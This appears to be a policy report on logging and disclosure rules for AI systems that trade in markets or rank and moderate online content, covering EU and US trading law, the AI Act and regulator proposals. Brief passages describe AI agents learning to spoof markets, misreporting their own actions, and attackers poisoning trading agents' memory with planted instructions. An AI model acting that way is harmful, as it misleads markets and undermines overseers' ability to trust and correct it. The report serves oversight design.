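# Disclosure and logging requirements for AI systems that intervene in markets or information flows

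## What counts as an intervention, and what can be recorded or disclosed

AI systems place and cancel orders in financial markets, and they rank, remove, label and write much of what people read. Disclosure and logging requirements specify what these systems must record about such actions, whom their operators must tell, and when. Securities law and platform law have mostly dealt with markets and information flows separately, but an episode from April 2025 shows how hard it is to keep the two apart.

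On Monday 7 April 2025, US share prices were still falling after President Trump's announcement of new tariffs five days earlier, when a false post on the social network X claimed that he was considering a 90-day pause. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, swung from -4.7% to +3.4%, according to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by AFM, the Dutch authority for financial markets. Trillions of dollars in market value were gained and lost before the White House denied the story. AFM attributes the swing to a feedback loop in which digital channels amplified one unverified claim, trading models took it in, and many market participants reacted the same way at once.

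In *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, Czopek (2025) traced the claim to a noncommittal answer that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, gave on Fox News at about 8:30. The market had already started to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first post. That post came from an account with nearly 700 followers (AFM gives just over 1,100), whose owner later wrote that trading desks had begun circulating the headline at 10:09. At 10:13 an account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim. Its owner told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had made the headline look credible. CNBC then aired the claim, Reuters published and later withdrew a story that relied on CNBC, and at 10:33 CNBC reported the White House's denial.

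So the rumour moved prices, and those price moves made the rumour more credible. Czopek could not establish where the headline came from. AFM presents no order data for those minutes, so the role it attributes to trading models is plausible but unproven. Records linking the 10:09 orders to the messages that prompted them could settle the matter.

### Acts, as opposed to analysis

An intervention is an act by an AI system that changes prices, trading or the information people see. Analysis that nobody acts on does not count. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which AFM adopts, is broader. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, including a system whose forecasts nobody reads.

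Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, puts the distinction in formal terms. An agent receives signals *X*: prices, the state of the market, and news or other text. From these it produces a "decision object" *D*, which is a proposed action together with the constraints and reasoning that justify it. What reaches the market is a separate quantity:

*q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*)

Λ stands for the approval rules, limits and checks between a proposal and an order. *A* is autonomy depth, or how far the agent can act without a human, on a scale from 0 to 1. *S* is supervisory observability, which measures on the same scale how well the firm or a regulator can reconstruct the agent's decision path and step in. Two agents can arrive at the same *D* and still send orders of very different size and speed, so the intervention is *q*.

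In Gong's model, the sum of everyone's *q* moves the market and so helps produce the next round of signals. Since *X* includes news, the notation can also cover a platform's AI, which changes what trading agents read when it pushes a post up or down. Gong has not calibrated the model to data, and it does not estimate the size of any of these effects. It is useful for showing that an operator can make a record at the signals, the proposal, the checks and the act.

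The most familiar kind of intervention is order placement, which includes changing, routing and cancelling orders. Cancelled orders matter because an order can move prices without leading to a trade, and a list of completed trades would not include it. AFM gives the example of spoofing, where a trader places orders to create an appearance of demand or supply. A self-learning algorithm that is selling may learn that placing buy orders raises the price it gets, even though nobody programmed it to mislead anyone.

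Market makers stand ready to both buy and sell. *Social media high‐frequency trading and market making after‐hours* (Scharnowski, 2026) describes designated market makers, who commit to an exchange that they will continuously quote prices for both buying and selling. A system that withdraws its quotes during a panic, as many traders did in the US flash crash of May 2010, has intervened even though it has not traded.

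On platforms, it is easy to identify when a post has been removed or given a warning label. Interventions in ranking are harder to identify because software chooses the position of every post in a ranked feed, so there is no untouched order to compare against. A log of every placement would amount to a copy of every user's feed. A workable rule therefore has to apply only to departures from the usual ranking, such as a decision to cut the reach of posts on one subject.

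An AI system that only generates content may still move a price. In May 2023, a fake, AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and Dow futures dropped momentarily, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recounts. AFM points to Moltbook, a social platform where large numbers of AI agents generate and amplify content, and warns that such material can add to volatility where it feeds into trading systems. It also cites an analysis by the firm Profound of 680 million AI citations, in which Reddit accounted for over 6% of those made by Perplexity, an AI search service. Text planted on a forum can therefore reach a trading model indirectly.

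### How far the systems act on their own in late 2026

In April 2026 AFM judged that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and that human-designed approvals and governance typically still applied. That still looks right for professional firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The figures describe only the firms that took part. In the United States, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade execution agents among the types that member firms of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, are beginning to explore. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their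 human counterparts* (2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in saying so, though their answer fits the survey.

Retail brokers have moved much faster. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated share-trading account, through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. Under its terms, an agent may place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. At the end of September it began offering built-in agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that a customer can tell an agent in plain English to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or to run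 a strategy overnight. Customers can choose whether to approve each trade. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents, and eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect agents too. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, adds ThinkMarkets, IG and the trading-software company MetaQuotes.

The reported figures don't clearly show how much of this activity is intervention. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same figure as uses of Robinhood's tools. That is much more plausible, because 30 million trades a day from 150,000 accounts would mean 200 per account. Many of those uses are presumably price checks and research. The head of ThinkMarkets told Adoni that most people used its plug-in for analysis and research, although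 the trading volume it generated was rising.

A trader who approves each of an AI agent's proposals formally takes the action, but the approval means less as the proposals come faster. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was unrealistic to expect a person to review each action at the speed of agentic trading.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AI system and is legally responsible for it. For a bank or a platform, it is usually clear who that is. *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (Poultney, 2026) reports a November 2026 statement by four UK regulators that organisations which deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for their use. It is less clear who the operator is when a retail customer connects one company's model to another company's trading platform. Robinhood told Adoni that customers alone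 are responsible for what their agents do. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility to fall on those who have control and can prevent harm, which would include the broker as well. Until courts or legislators decide, a duty to keep records could fall on someone who holds only some of them.

### The four choices in any rule

Anyone writing a rule for these interventions has to decide what the system records, whom the operator tells and when, and who may see the records that are not disclosed.

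The basic record is a log of time-stamped entries that a system makes automatically as it acts. A log can contain only the order, price and time, or it can also include the signals, the proposal and the checks. A reader would learn little from the instruction alone. Adoni reports that in recent public contests in which AI models traded real money, the models made very different decisions even when they had the same instructions.

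Unlike a single log, an audit trail links records so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened and in what order. On 7 April 2025, an exchange's log could show that buying picked up at 10:09, and X's log could show a post at 10:11. Only a trail that also included the messages between trading desks could connect the two. The volume of data makes this harder. *The Trump Effect*, by the market-data company BMLL, shows order-book updates in US shares rising from 2 billion in February 2025 to nearly 9 billion by 7 April. AFM adds that complex models draw on many data feeds and vendors, and that the trail can lose detail at each one. Aristidou thinks a lawsuit may at first depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, and only later on who is liable.

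Disclosing an intervention is separate from recording it. Contemporaneous notice is a statement that an intervention has taken place, made at the time or within a short fixed period afterward. It need not reveal much else. The operator might give it to the customer, the author of a post, everyone in the market, or only the supervisor, the public authority that enforces the rules.

A record can also have sealed contents, which are details that the operator fixes when the intervention happens and withholds from the public until a set date or event. A sealed record differs from an ordinary secret because the operator cannot decide afterwards what it contains or whether it will be released. Until the release, a supervisor, court, legislature or auditor may have oversight access, the right to read what the public cannot.

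Under Robinhood's arrangement of May 2026, a real-time feed records the AI agent's activity, and the customer gets a push notification whenever the agent trades. Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Yet Robinhood also says in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that data shared with an AI provider falls under that provider's terms. Another company may therefore hold part of the audit trail. The announcement does not provide for telling the other party to a trade that the buyer was a machine.

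### An invented example and four views

The next four sections return to the following invented case. Bond prices are falling in a panic, and a false rumour is spreading online. A public stabilisation fund, a state body that buys assets to calm disorderly markets, runs an AI agent. Over 40 minutes the agent buys EUR 400 million of bonds in 1,300 orders, or roughly one every 1.8 seconds. In the same period a social platform's AI reduces the reach of 2,100 posts that repeat the rumour, without deleting any. The operators are the fund and the platform, and the four choices look different for each.

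| | The fund's bond purchases | The platform's treatment of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| What could the system record? | Each order and cancellation, the data the agent read, its price limits, any human approval | Each post, the reason for the cut, the size of the cut, the version of the model |
| Whom could the operator tell? | Sellers, other bondholders, the public, the market's supervisor | Authors, readers, the public, the platform's supervisor |
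| When? | During the 40 minutes, the same day, or months later | As each post loses reach, the same day, or months later |
| Who could open the rest? | A legislature, an auditor, a court, the supervisor | A court, an auditor, the supervisor |

There are four main views on how to fill in such a table. The first is that existing trading and record-keeping rules are enough, because they bind the operator whatever technology it uses. The second is that AI systems need their own decision record, showing what the system took in and how it arrived at the act. The third is that the affected people come first, so the operator should tell sellers and authors at the time. The fourth is that the operator should announce the act promptly but seal the details until a date or event fixed in advance, with oversight access in the meantime.

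## The view that existing trading and record-keeping rules are enough

When an AI agent sends an order to an exchange today, a regulated firm usually has to answer for that order and keep a record of it. People who hold this view think these duties already cover most of what is needed. They would apply the same securities law to an AI system's trades as to any other trade, without adding requirements because a model was involved.

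### Why tie the rules to the firm

FINRA, the US brokers' body, takes this position. Its rules are "intended to be technology neutral", Ruppert writes, and they and the securities laws still apply when a member firm uses generative AI. A broker therefore can't excuse a manipulative order by saying that a model came up with it. That gives the firm a reason to keep evidence for its defence, even evidence that no rule requires, though the incentive is weaker where the firm expects the evidence to look bad.

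*AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), makes the fullest case for this view. FMSB is a private body led by participants in wholesale markets, so its members would bear the cost of any new rules. It argues that risk depends much more on how complex and broad a task is than on the technique used. For example, one common type of algorithm spreads a large order over the day to keep the average price close to the market's. It may use AI to forecast trading volume while ordinary code splits the order and sends the pieces. A bot that decides for itself what to buy has a much harder task, though it may use the same kind of model.

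FMSB also stresses that firms put their limits outside the model. A price collar, which blocks orders too far from the current price, works the same way whether a person or a neural network proposed the order. FMSB therefore sees no "clear need for a separate, AI-specific regulatory framework".

Rules that name a technique also have to define it, which is difficult. FMSB describes a spectrum from ordinary regression to language models, and notes that practitioners disagree about whether some machine learning counts as AI. If extra duties applied only past a certain point on that spectrum, a firm could avoid them by choosing a model that falls before it.

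Descriptions of the technology also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, FMSB wrote that, as far as it knew, firms were not using generative AI in direct trading applications. Three months later, Robinhood let retail customers connect such models to a trading account. This does not prove FMSB wrong, because it was writing about wholesale markets. But its reassurance rests partly on the claim that no market-facing system runs without human supervision, which could become outdated as quickly as any definition.

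Retail traders have run automated scripts called Expert Advisors for years. In *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, Bonabi (2026) sees an AI agent mainly as a way to write the same instructions in English. Bonabi, a lawyer who founded a compliance-software company, would still expect a broker to be able to reconstruct the customer's instruction, the AI's interpretation of it and the resulting order. Before agents of this kind were on the market, the federation of Europe's exchanges, FESE (2021), told the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, that EU trading law provided "well-functioning and appropriate frameworks" for the risks of algorithmic trading.

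### One order through EU law

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, has applied since January 2018. Its Article 17 covers algorithmic trading, and a more detailed regulation, known as RTS 6, sets out what firms must do. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses a machine-learning model to buy shares on an exchange.

The bank must test the model before it sends its first order and again after any substantial change. It must also record material changes to the trading software under the RTS 6 chapter on *General Organisational Requirements*, noting when each change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. Once a year the bank reviews its algorithms, its approval process and its compliance with Article 17, and issues a validation report.

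Each order then has to pass automatic limits on price, value and volume, and the bank also caps the number of messages it sends. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function both monitor it in real time (Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, 2026). RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The bank must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

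If the order leads to a trade, the bank reports the trade to its supervisor by the close of the next working day, but it does not have to report the order. The European Commission (2016) explained in its memorandum to the rules on order data that firms and trading venues keep that data for five years and provide it on request. So the supervisor automatically sees what the bank bought, but has to ask for the bank's own record of orders it cancelled.

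The RTS 6 chapter titled *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions* sets a stricter duty for high-frequency firms, which must record each order in a set format immediately after submitting it. According to ESMA, that format applies only when a firm trades algorithmically on its own account, on a trading venue, in liquid instruments.

The trade report also has one field identifying the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another identifying the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The firm chooses a code for each algorithm, which must be unique and used consistently. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study with 19 practitioners, describes this "tagging" as a way for the firm to keep a clear audit trail of when it used an algorithm. A supervisor who notices a burst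 of odd trades can sort them by code, then ask the firm for the tests and change history of the algorithm behind them.

However, the code is only a label and does not show what information the algorithm read or how it weighed it. When a person and an algorithm both help execute a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. If a trader approves an agent's proposals by the dozen, the report could therefore name the trader and omit the agent. Firms may also label inconsistently. The interview study recounts research by Coombs (2016) on a 2013 German law that inspired much of RTS 6. In 15 individual and group interviews, Coombs found that "creative interpretation" of the tagging rules was commonplace. That evidence is old and comes from few people, but firms still assign their own codes under the EU rules.

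These duties were still in place in 2026. ESMA has paused changes to transaction reports and order-book data during a wider review, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From ESMA’s 2025 Report On Quality And Use Of Data*. On 2 July 2026 it recommended that firms report each transaction once, for several supervisory purposes, but Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor* (2026) notes that this needs new legislation. The UK, which kept the EU rules after Brexit, has gone further. The FCA will cut the transaction report from 65 fields to 52 in April 2028, according to National Law Review's *FCA Finalises Overhaul of UK Transaction Reporting* (2026). The argument that supervisors already receive the data is a little weaker when regulators are asking for less of it, and in the UK its strength will depend on whether the remaining fields include the algorithm codes.

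### ESMA applies the old rules to AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on 26 February, tells national supervisors how to apply both to AI. Although the briefing is not binding, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

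ESMA reads "algorithmic trading" broadly, to include any trading in which a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Software that only passes an order to a venue does not count, and neither does software that points out an opportunity to a trader who then trades by hand. A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each of an AI agent's proposals if the agent has already set the price or quantity. CMS thinks this reading may overstate how many firms the rules cover, because many asset managers have no direct connection to a trading venue.

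ESMA says that a firm using someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. The firm's contracts must let it review data, records and test documents, and let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. This could be demanding for a firm whose agent runs on a language model from an outside AI company. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider among the changes that may call for new tests. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm will struggle to comply if it doesn't know when its supplier altered the model.

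ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in the annual self-assessment. It asks for an article-by-article document that gives reasons, which responds to an old complaint: during an earlier ESMA review, many practitioners said that firms had little guidance and that the resulting reports were of questionable use to supervisors. The firm must also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. (AI trading is not on the EU AI Act's current list of high-risk uses, so that law's logging duty for high-risk systems does not apply to it.)

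Defenders of the existing rules disagree about what the rules require. ESMA expects algorithms to be explainable. FMSB argued in the same month that attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models will reach practical limits, and that firms should focus on monitoring outputs. CMS says that many AI tools may not be explainable at all. If ESMA is right about the law and FMSB is right about the technology, some firms already do not comply with the rules.

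### The American rules

US law divides the same requirements among several rules. Under the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must control the risk of their orders. The broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

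The 2012 SEC rule that created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of US orders, goes further than EU law in requiring brokers to report orders as well as trades. Brokers must report when they receive, originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The reports are due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. They identify the customer and the brokers, and give the times and terms of the order, but have no field for the reasoning behind it. The database covers shares and listed options but not bonds.

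Rule 17a-3 lists the records a US broker must make, including a ticket for each order, and Rule 17a-4 sets out which records it must preserve and for how long. Rule 17a-4 covers all communications relating to the broker's "business as such". If the instructions given to an AI model and its answers count as such communications, brokers already have to keep part of the record of how a decision was made. If not, they must keep the order but may delete the exchange that led to it.

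In September 2024, Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* already applied Rule 17a-4 to the AI functions of Zoom and Microsoft products. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* presents arguments for and against retention. One argument against it is that a prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, and people do not normally say that they communicate with a spreadsheet. Another is that a prompt may not relate to the broker's business as such, for example when a compliance officer asks a chatbot to draft an internal policy.

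Other arguments favor treating prompts as communications that firms must keep. A prompt goes to another company, whose staff may in some cases read it, and FINRA already treats what a chatbot tells investors as the firm's own communication. Keeping prompts would also serve the purpose of the rules, since prompts can show whether staff took shortcuts. For trading agents, the argument that prompts fall outside a broker's "business as such" seems weak. An instruction to buy bonds is plainly part of that business, so the dispute is over whether a message to a machine counts as a communication.

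As of 22 July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether an AI prompt or its output is a record, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026). Firms were nonetheless moving towards keeping both. Saurack suggests that firms retain AI exchanges tied to customer information by default, generally for at least three years.

In November 2025, SIFMA, the industry's main trade association, asked the SEC to exclude "inputs to and outputs from AI platforms and tools" from the communications that firms must keep, according to Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025). The SEC had already charged more than 100 firms over unretained messages and imposed $2.2 billion in fines, so firms understandably want clearer limits. But the argument that the present record-keeping rules are adequate for AI depends on those rules staying as they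 are, and part of the industry is trying to narrow how they apply to AI.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

US firms have resisted giving regulators wider access before. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required firms that traded by algorithm to store their source code, with its history of changes, and open it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

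Trading firms answered that the code was their most valuable secret. A rival who obtained it could copy a firm's strategy or trade against it, and the firms did not trust a government agency to protect the code from hackers and leaks. They also objected to having to hand it over without a subpoena, which they could have contested in court first. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, took up these objections.

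In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise that would let its staff obtain source code through either a subpoena or a "special call" that the commissioners had to approve. Giancarlo voted against this too, because a special call would still let staff bypass the subpoena process. He became chairman the following year. The CFTC withdrew the proposed Regulation AT in June 2020 and that December adopted a short set of risk principles instead, which have no provision on source code. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

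A decision log records what a system took in and did on a given day, whereas source code shows only what it could do. The code of a neural network reveals even less, because most of the network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. Yet a log of every signal that an agent acted on could expose a strategy nearly as well as the code, so firms will probably raise the same objections to it. A rule that gave supervisors access without a legal process or strong safeguards would probably fail too. But much of the firms' opposition concerned who could read the code and on what terms, which leaves room for a duty to keep logs that outsiders can open only under strict conditions.

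### What the rules would record of the bond purchases

If a bank's agent had made the invented fund's bond purchases on an EU trading venue, the supervisor would have reports of all the trades by the end of the next working day. The supervisor could then ask for the orders, the algorithm's test results and the record of changes to its software. The bank would not have the duties that apply to high-frequency trading, because the agent sent only about one order every two seconds. Those duties broadly apply when an algorithm averages at least two messages a second in one instrument or four across a venue.

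It is harder to tell which rules would apply to a public fund. MiFID II exempts central banks, national bodies with similar functions and public bodies that intervene in the management of public debt. A stabilisation fund would probably fit one of these descriptions. According to ESMA's briefing, Article 17 still binds some exempt traders if they are members of an exchange, but the briefing does not list the exemption for public bodies among those affected. The fund's duties would then depend on whether it traded through a broker.

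| | A bank buys the bonds on a trading venue | The exempt fund buys them through a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and cancellations | The bank and the venue keep them for five years | The broker and the venue keep them for five years |
| Completed trades | The bank reports them by the next working day | The broker reports them by the next working day |
| Algorithm that decided to buy | The bank gives its code | The report names the fund but not its algorithm |
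| Changes to the agent's software | The bank records them | Depends on the kind of access the broker provides |
| What the agent read before each order | No express duty | No express duty |

The broker's report leaves out the fund's algorithm because the investment-decision field covers only decisions made inside the reporting firm. If the broker gives the fund direct electronic access, meaning the fund's orders go to the venue under the broker's name, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for the fund's compliance with the algorithmic trading rules. The broker would then have good reason to demand the agent's test records.

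In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail would hold no record of the orders in the example because it does not cover bonds. Brokers report completed trades in most bonds to a separate FINRA system, but cancelled orders would appear only in the brokers' own files. Neither the European nor the American trading rules apply to the social platform in the example.

### Orders without reasons

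Critics of this view say that existing rules preserve a record of an agent's orders but not its reasons for placing them. In the bond case, the agent may have bought because prices fell below a limit set by the fund's managers, or because it read the false rumour and treated it as evidence of panic. The 1,300 orders could be identical either way, but in the second case anyone who can spread a rumour can make a public fund buy bonds. The managers would need to know that before they switch the agent on again.

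Defenders reply that securities law has never made human traders write down their thoughts, and that a model's own account of its reasons might be false. Supervisors catch manipulation by looking at patterns of orders and cancellations. FMSB adds that even if nobody can say why a model forecast a certain price, firms can judge the model by comparing its forecast with the price that followed. Article 17 also lets a supervisor ask a firm at any time for information about its strategies and systems.

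Existing rules are adequate for some purposes. One of FMSB's case studies describes two hypothetical firms whose learning agents make markets in corporate bonds and might learn to spoof on their own. EU law forbids orders that give misleading signals, and supervisors generally do not have to prove the trader's intent, so order records may be enough to stop the practice. US futures law, however, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, so evidence about how the agent came to place the orders could decide a case there. FMSB concedes that agents with this much autonomy would create difficulties for the existing framework.

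AI systems can also be harder to investigate afterwards than human traders, which weakens the view that existing rules are enough. An investigator can question a trader months later and read the messages the trader received, but by then an AI model may have been replaced and its news feed may be gone. A supervisor's right to ask for information is of little use if the firm never saved it.

FMSB's standard for testing models recommends that validation should show, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. To repeat the agent's decision at minute 12 of the panic, the fund would need the prices and posts that the agent read, its instructions and the exact version of the model. The fund could keep all of these without claiming to know why the agent acted. RTS 6 requires firms to record material changes to their software, which helps identify the version,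 but it does not expressly require them to save the inputs to each decision. A firm can therefore comply with every rule in this section and still be unable to carry out FMSB's recommended test on its most important orders.

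## The view that AI systems need their own record of decisions

People who hold this view want the law to require operators to save an AI system's inputs and state each time it acts, because existing rules don't fully cover the inputs.

Proposals of this kind call for two types of record. A model history covers the model's versions, training and any changes to its goals, while a decision record covers a single act, including the information the system had then and the limits it was under. Regulators have mostly asked for the history, but the managers of the hypothetical stabilisation fund would need both.

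### When behaviour changes and the software does not

The tests that RTS 6 requires work well if an algorithm's behavior changes only when somebody edits it. However, AFM points out that a self-learning algorithm can drift while its code stays the same, because the data changes, the market enters a new phase or other traders react to what it does. In the bond case, the agent's first 390 orders would push up the prices it reads before the 391st. If it also learns from those prices, the fund is no longer running quite the model it tested, and the change history has no record of the difference.

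Azzutti (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, makes drift part of a wider criticism of EU financial law in *AI Governance after MiFID II*. Azzutti argues that technological neutrality, which defenders of the existing rules value, leaves MiFID II "functionally enabling yet normatively silent" on AI. The directive covers a trading model as soon as a firm uses one, but it does little to address the risks that come from a system that learns.

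Azzutti gives several examples from trading. Small changes to a model may never count as the "substantial updates" that require a new test, even though they alter how it trades. (ESMA's briefing now asks supervisors to watch for this.) A supervisor can ask a firm to describe its strategy, but the developers of a learning system may not understand its strategy well enough to describe it. Lawmakers wrote market abuse law with human traders in mind, so it is unclear who is liable when an algorithm discovers a manipulative tactic by itself.

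EU legislators wrote Article 17 after the flash crash of 2010 because they thought automated trading needed stricter rules than trading by hand. A further rule for learning systems would extend that reasoning. Defenders of the existing rules could object that a special regime for AI would abandon neutrality, but legislators already departed from neutrality in Article 17.

Azzutti would keep neutrality as a starting point and add duties that grow with the risk. Every AI system in investment services would have to meet a common baseline that includes auditability. Further duties would depend on who could be harmed, how complex the system and its supply chain are, and how far the harm could spread. Each firm would also keep an inventory of its AI systems. With an inventory, a supervisor would know which systems exist and could request their logs. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed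 such an inventory in November 2025, in a consultation on guidelines for financial institutions.

The article is a legal analysis. It does not specify what a firm should save for each decision, or describe an investigation that failed because a record was missing. It makes a good case that the rules have a gap, but a weaker case that a decision record is the best way to fill it.

### A history for each model and a sponsor for each agent

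AFM makes more specific proposals. It wants minimum documentation covering model versions, retraining, changes to the objective function (the quantity that a model learns to maximise) and "intervention logs". AFM does not define this last term, but it presumably means records of staff overriding or stopping a model, whereas this report uses "intervention" in a different sense.

The record is meant to let a firm prove that its safeguards still work. AFM warns that later training can wear away constraints that an earlier version respected. Suppose a firm trains a model to avoid placing orders it is likely to cancel, then retrains it to cut trading costs, and the model begins to spoof. With a dated history of the retraining, a supervisor could see in which version the behaviour changed and who approved that version.

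AFM states that RTS 6 requires firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards. If so, firms have an implied duty to save whatever they need to do this, including the inputs. AFM cites no specific article for this requirement, so a firm could reasonably read the regulation more narrowly, and an express duty would remove that doubt.

AFM also proposes that every agent that can submit, change, route or cancel an order have a "sponsor-of-record", a natural or legal person responsible for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. Without such a rule, the owner could be hard to trace through a chain of agents.

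AFM's general principle is that the people or firms that design, deploy, operate, supervise or benefit from an agent remain responsible for it. When a Robinhood customer connects an outside model, that could mean the customer, the broker and the AI company. Naming a sponsor in advance would settle whom a supervisor should approach first. But AFM does not explain how to choose the sponsor, and a broker allowed to choose would have good reason to name the customer, who holds the fewest records. The proposal would therefore work better if sponsors were also required to have access to the agent's logs. AFM offers both ideas for debate and describes trading between autonomous agents as hypothetical.

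### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act expressly requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, most of which fall under a list of uses in its Annex III. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring by the provider after sale, or monitoring by the deployer during use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, usually the operator.

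For most systems, Article 12 does not say which fields a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, which worried EU legislators enough that they prescribed fields. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. If these articles applied to the bond purchases, a software company that built the agent would have to design the logging, and the fund would have to keep whatever logs it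 controlled.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*).

The later date makes no difference to trading agents, because trading is not on the list. According to Azzutti, the only financial uses the Act explicitly treats as high-risk are credit scoring and access to essential financial services. From December 2027 a bank will need logs for a system that helps decide whether to lend someone EUR 2,000, but the Act would not require them for an agent that buys EUR 400 million of bonds. This is because the Act mainly aims to protect people's safety and fundamental rights. Azzutti therefore prefers to adapt the Act's approach within financial law, which also aims for orderly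 markets and financial stability.

Annex III does not cover ordinary feed ranking or content moderation either. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social platforms, but the final law left them out. The two closest entries cover AI that targets job advertisements and AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A system that reduces the reach of a rumour about bonds fits neither, so the platform in the example would have no logging duty under Article 12. Its duties to the people who wrote the posts come from a different law, the Digital Services Act.

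American bank supervisors have left a similar gap. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk. Guda and colleagues report that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to each bank's general risk management.

### International guidance and standards

The closest thing to an international agreement on audit trails for agents is scientific advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the results of a meeting held in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance, though in a personal capacity. A companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks, along with traceable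 identity and human oversight. According to that report, practice and evidence are considerably more mature for some principles than for others.

The report advises that monitoring for drift must run independently of the agent and must not depend on the agent's own reports. For the same reason, the surrounding software should write the log, because an agent that has gone wrong may also describe its actions wrongly. The report also cites a submission to US standards officials in which OpenAI argued that incidents can result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". A tool call is a request from the model to outside software, for example to fetch a price or send an order. A log of only the last call would miss such a cause.

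Casper and Mindermann also describe some working systems. Z.AI, a Chinese AI company, runs its AutoGLM agent in a cloud environment where people can replay every action. ByteDance's AGENTARMOR turns an agent's actions into a graph that software can check for security problems. The companies published these accounts of their own products, but the examples suggest that detailed records of an agent's actions are technically feasible.

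China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a research report on safety standards for agents and is developing a *Basic Specification for Agent Safety*. According to Casper and Mindermann, the specification is meant to cover an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Memory matters for audit trails because an agent may act on something it stored days earlier. AFM describes research in which attackers planted false instructions in the long-term memory of crypto-trading agents, and those instructions kept influencing the agents' actions. A log of only the latest prices and news would not contain the planted instructions.

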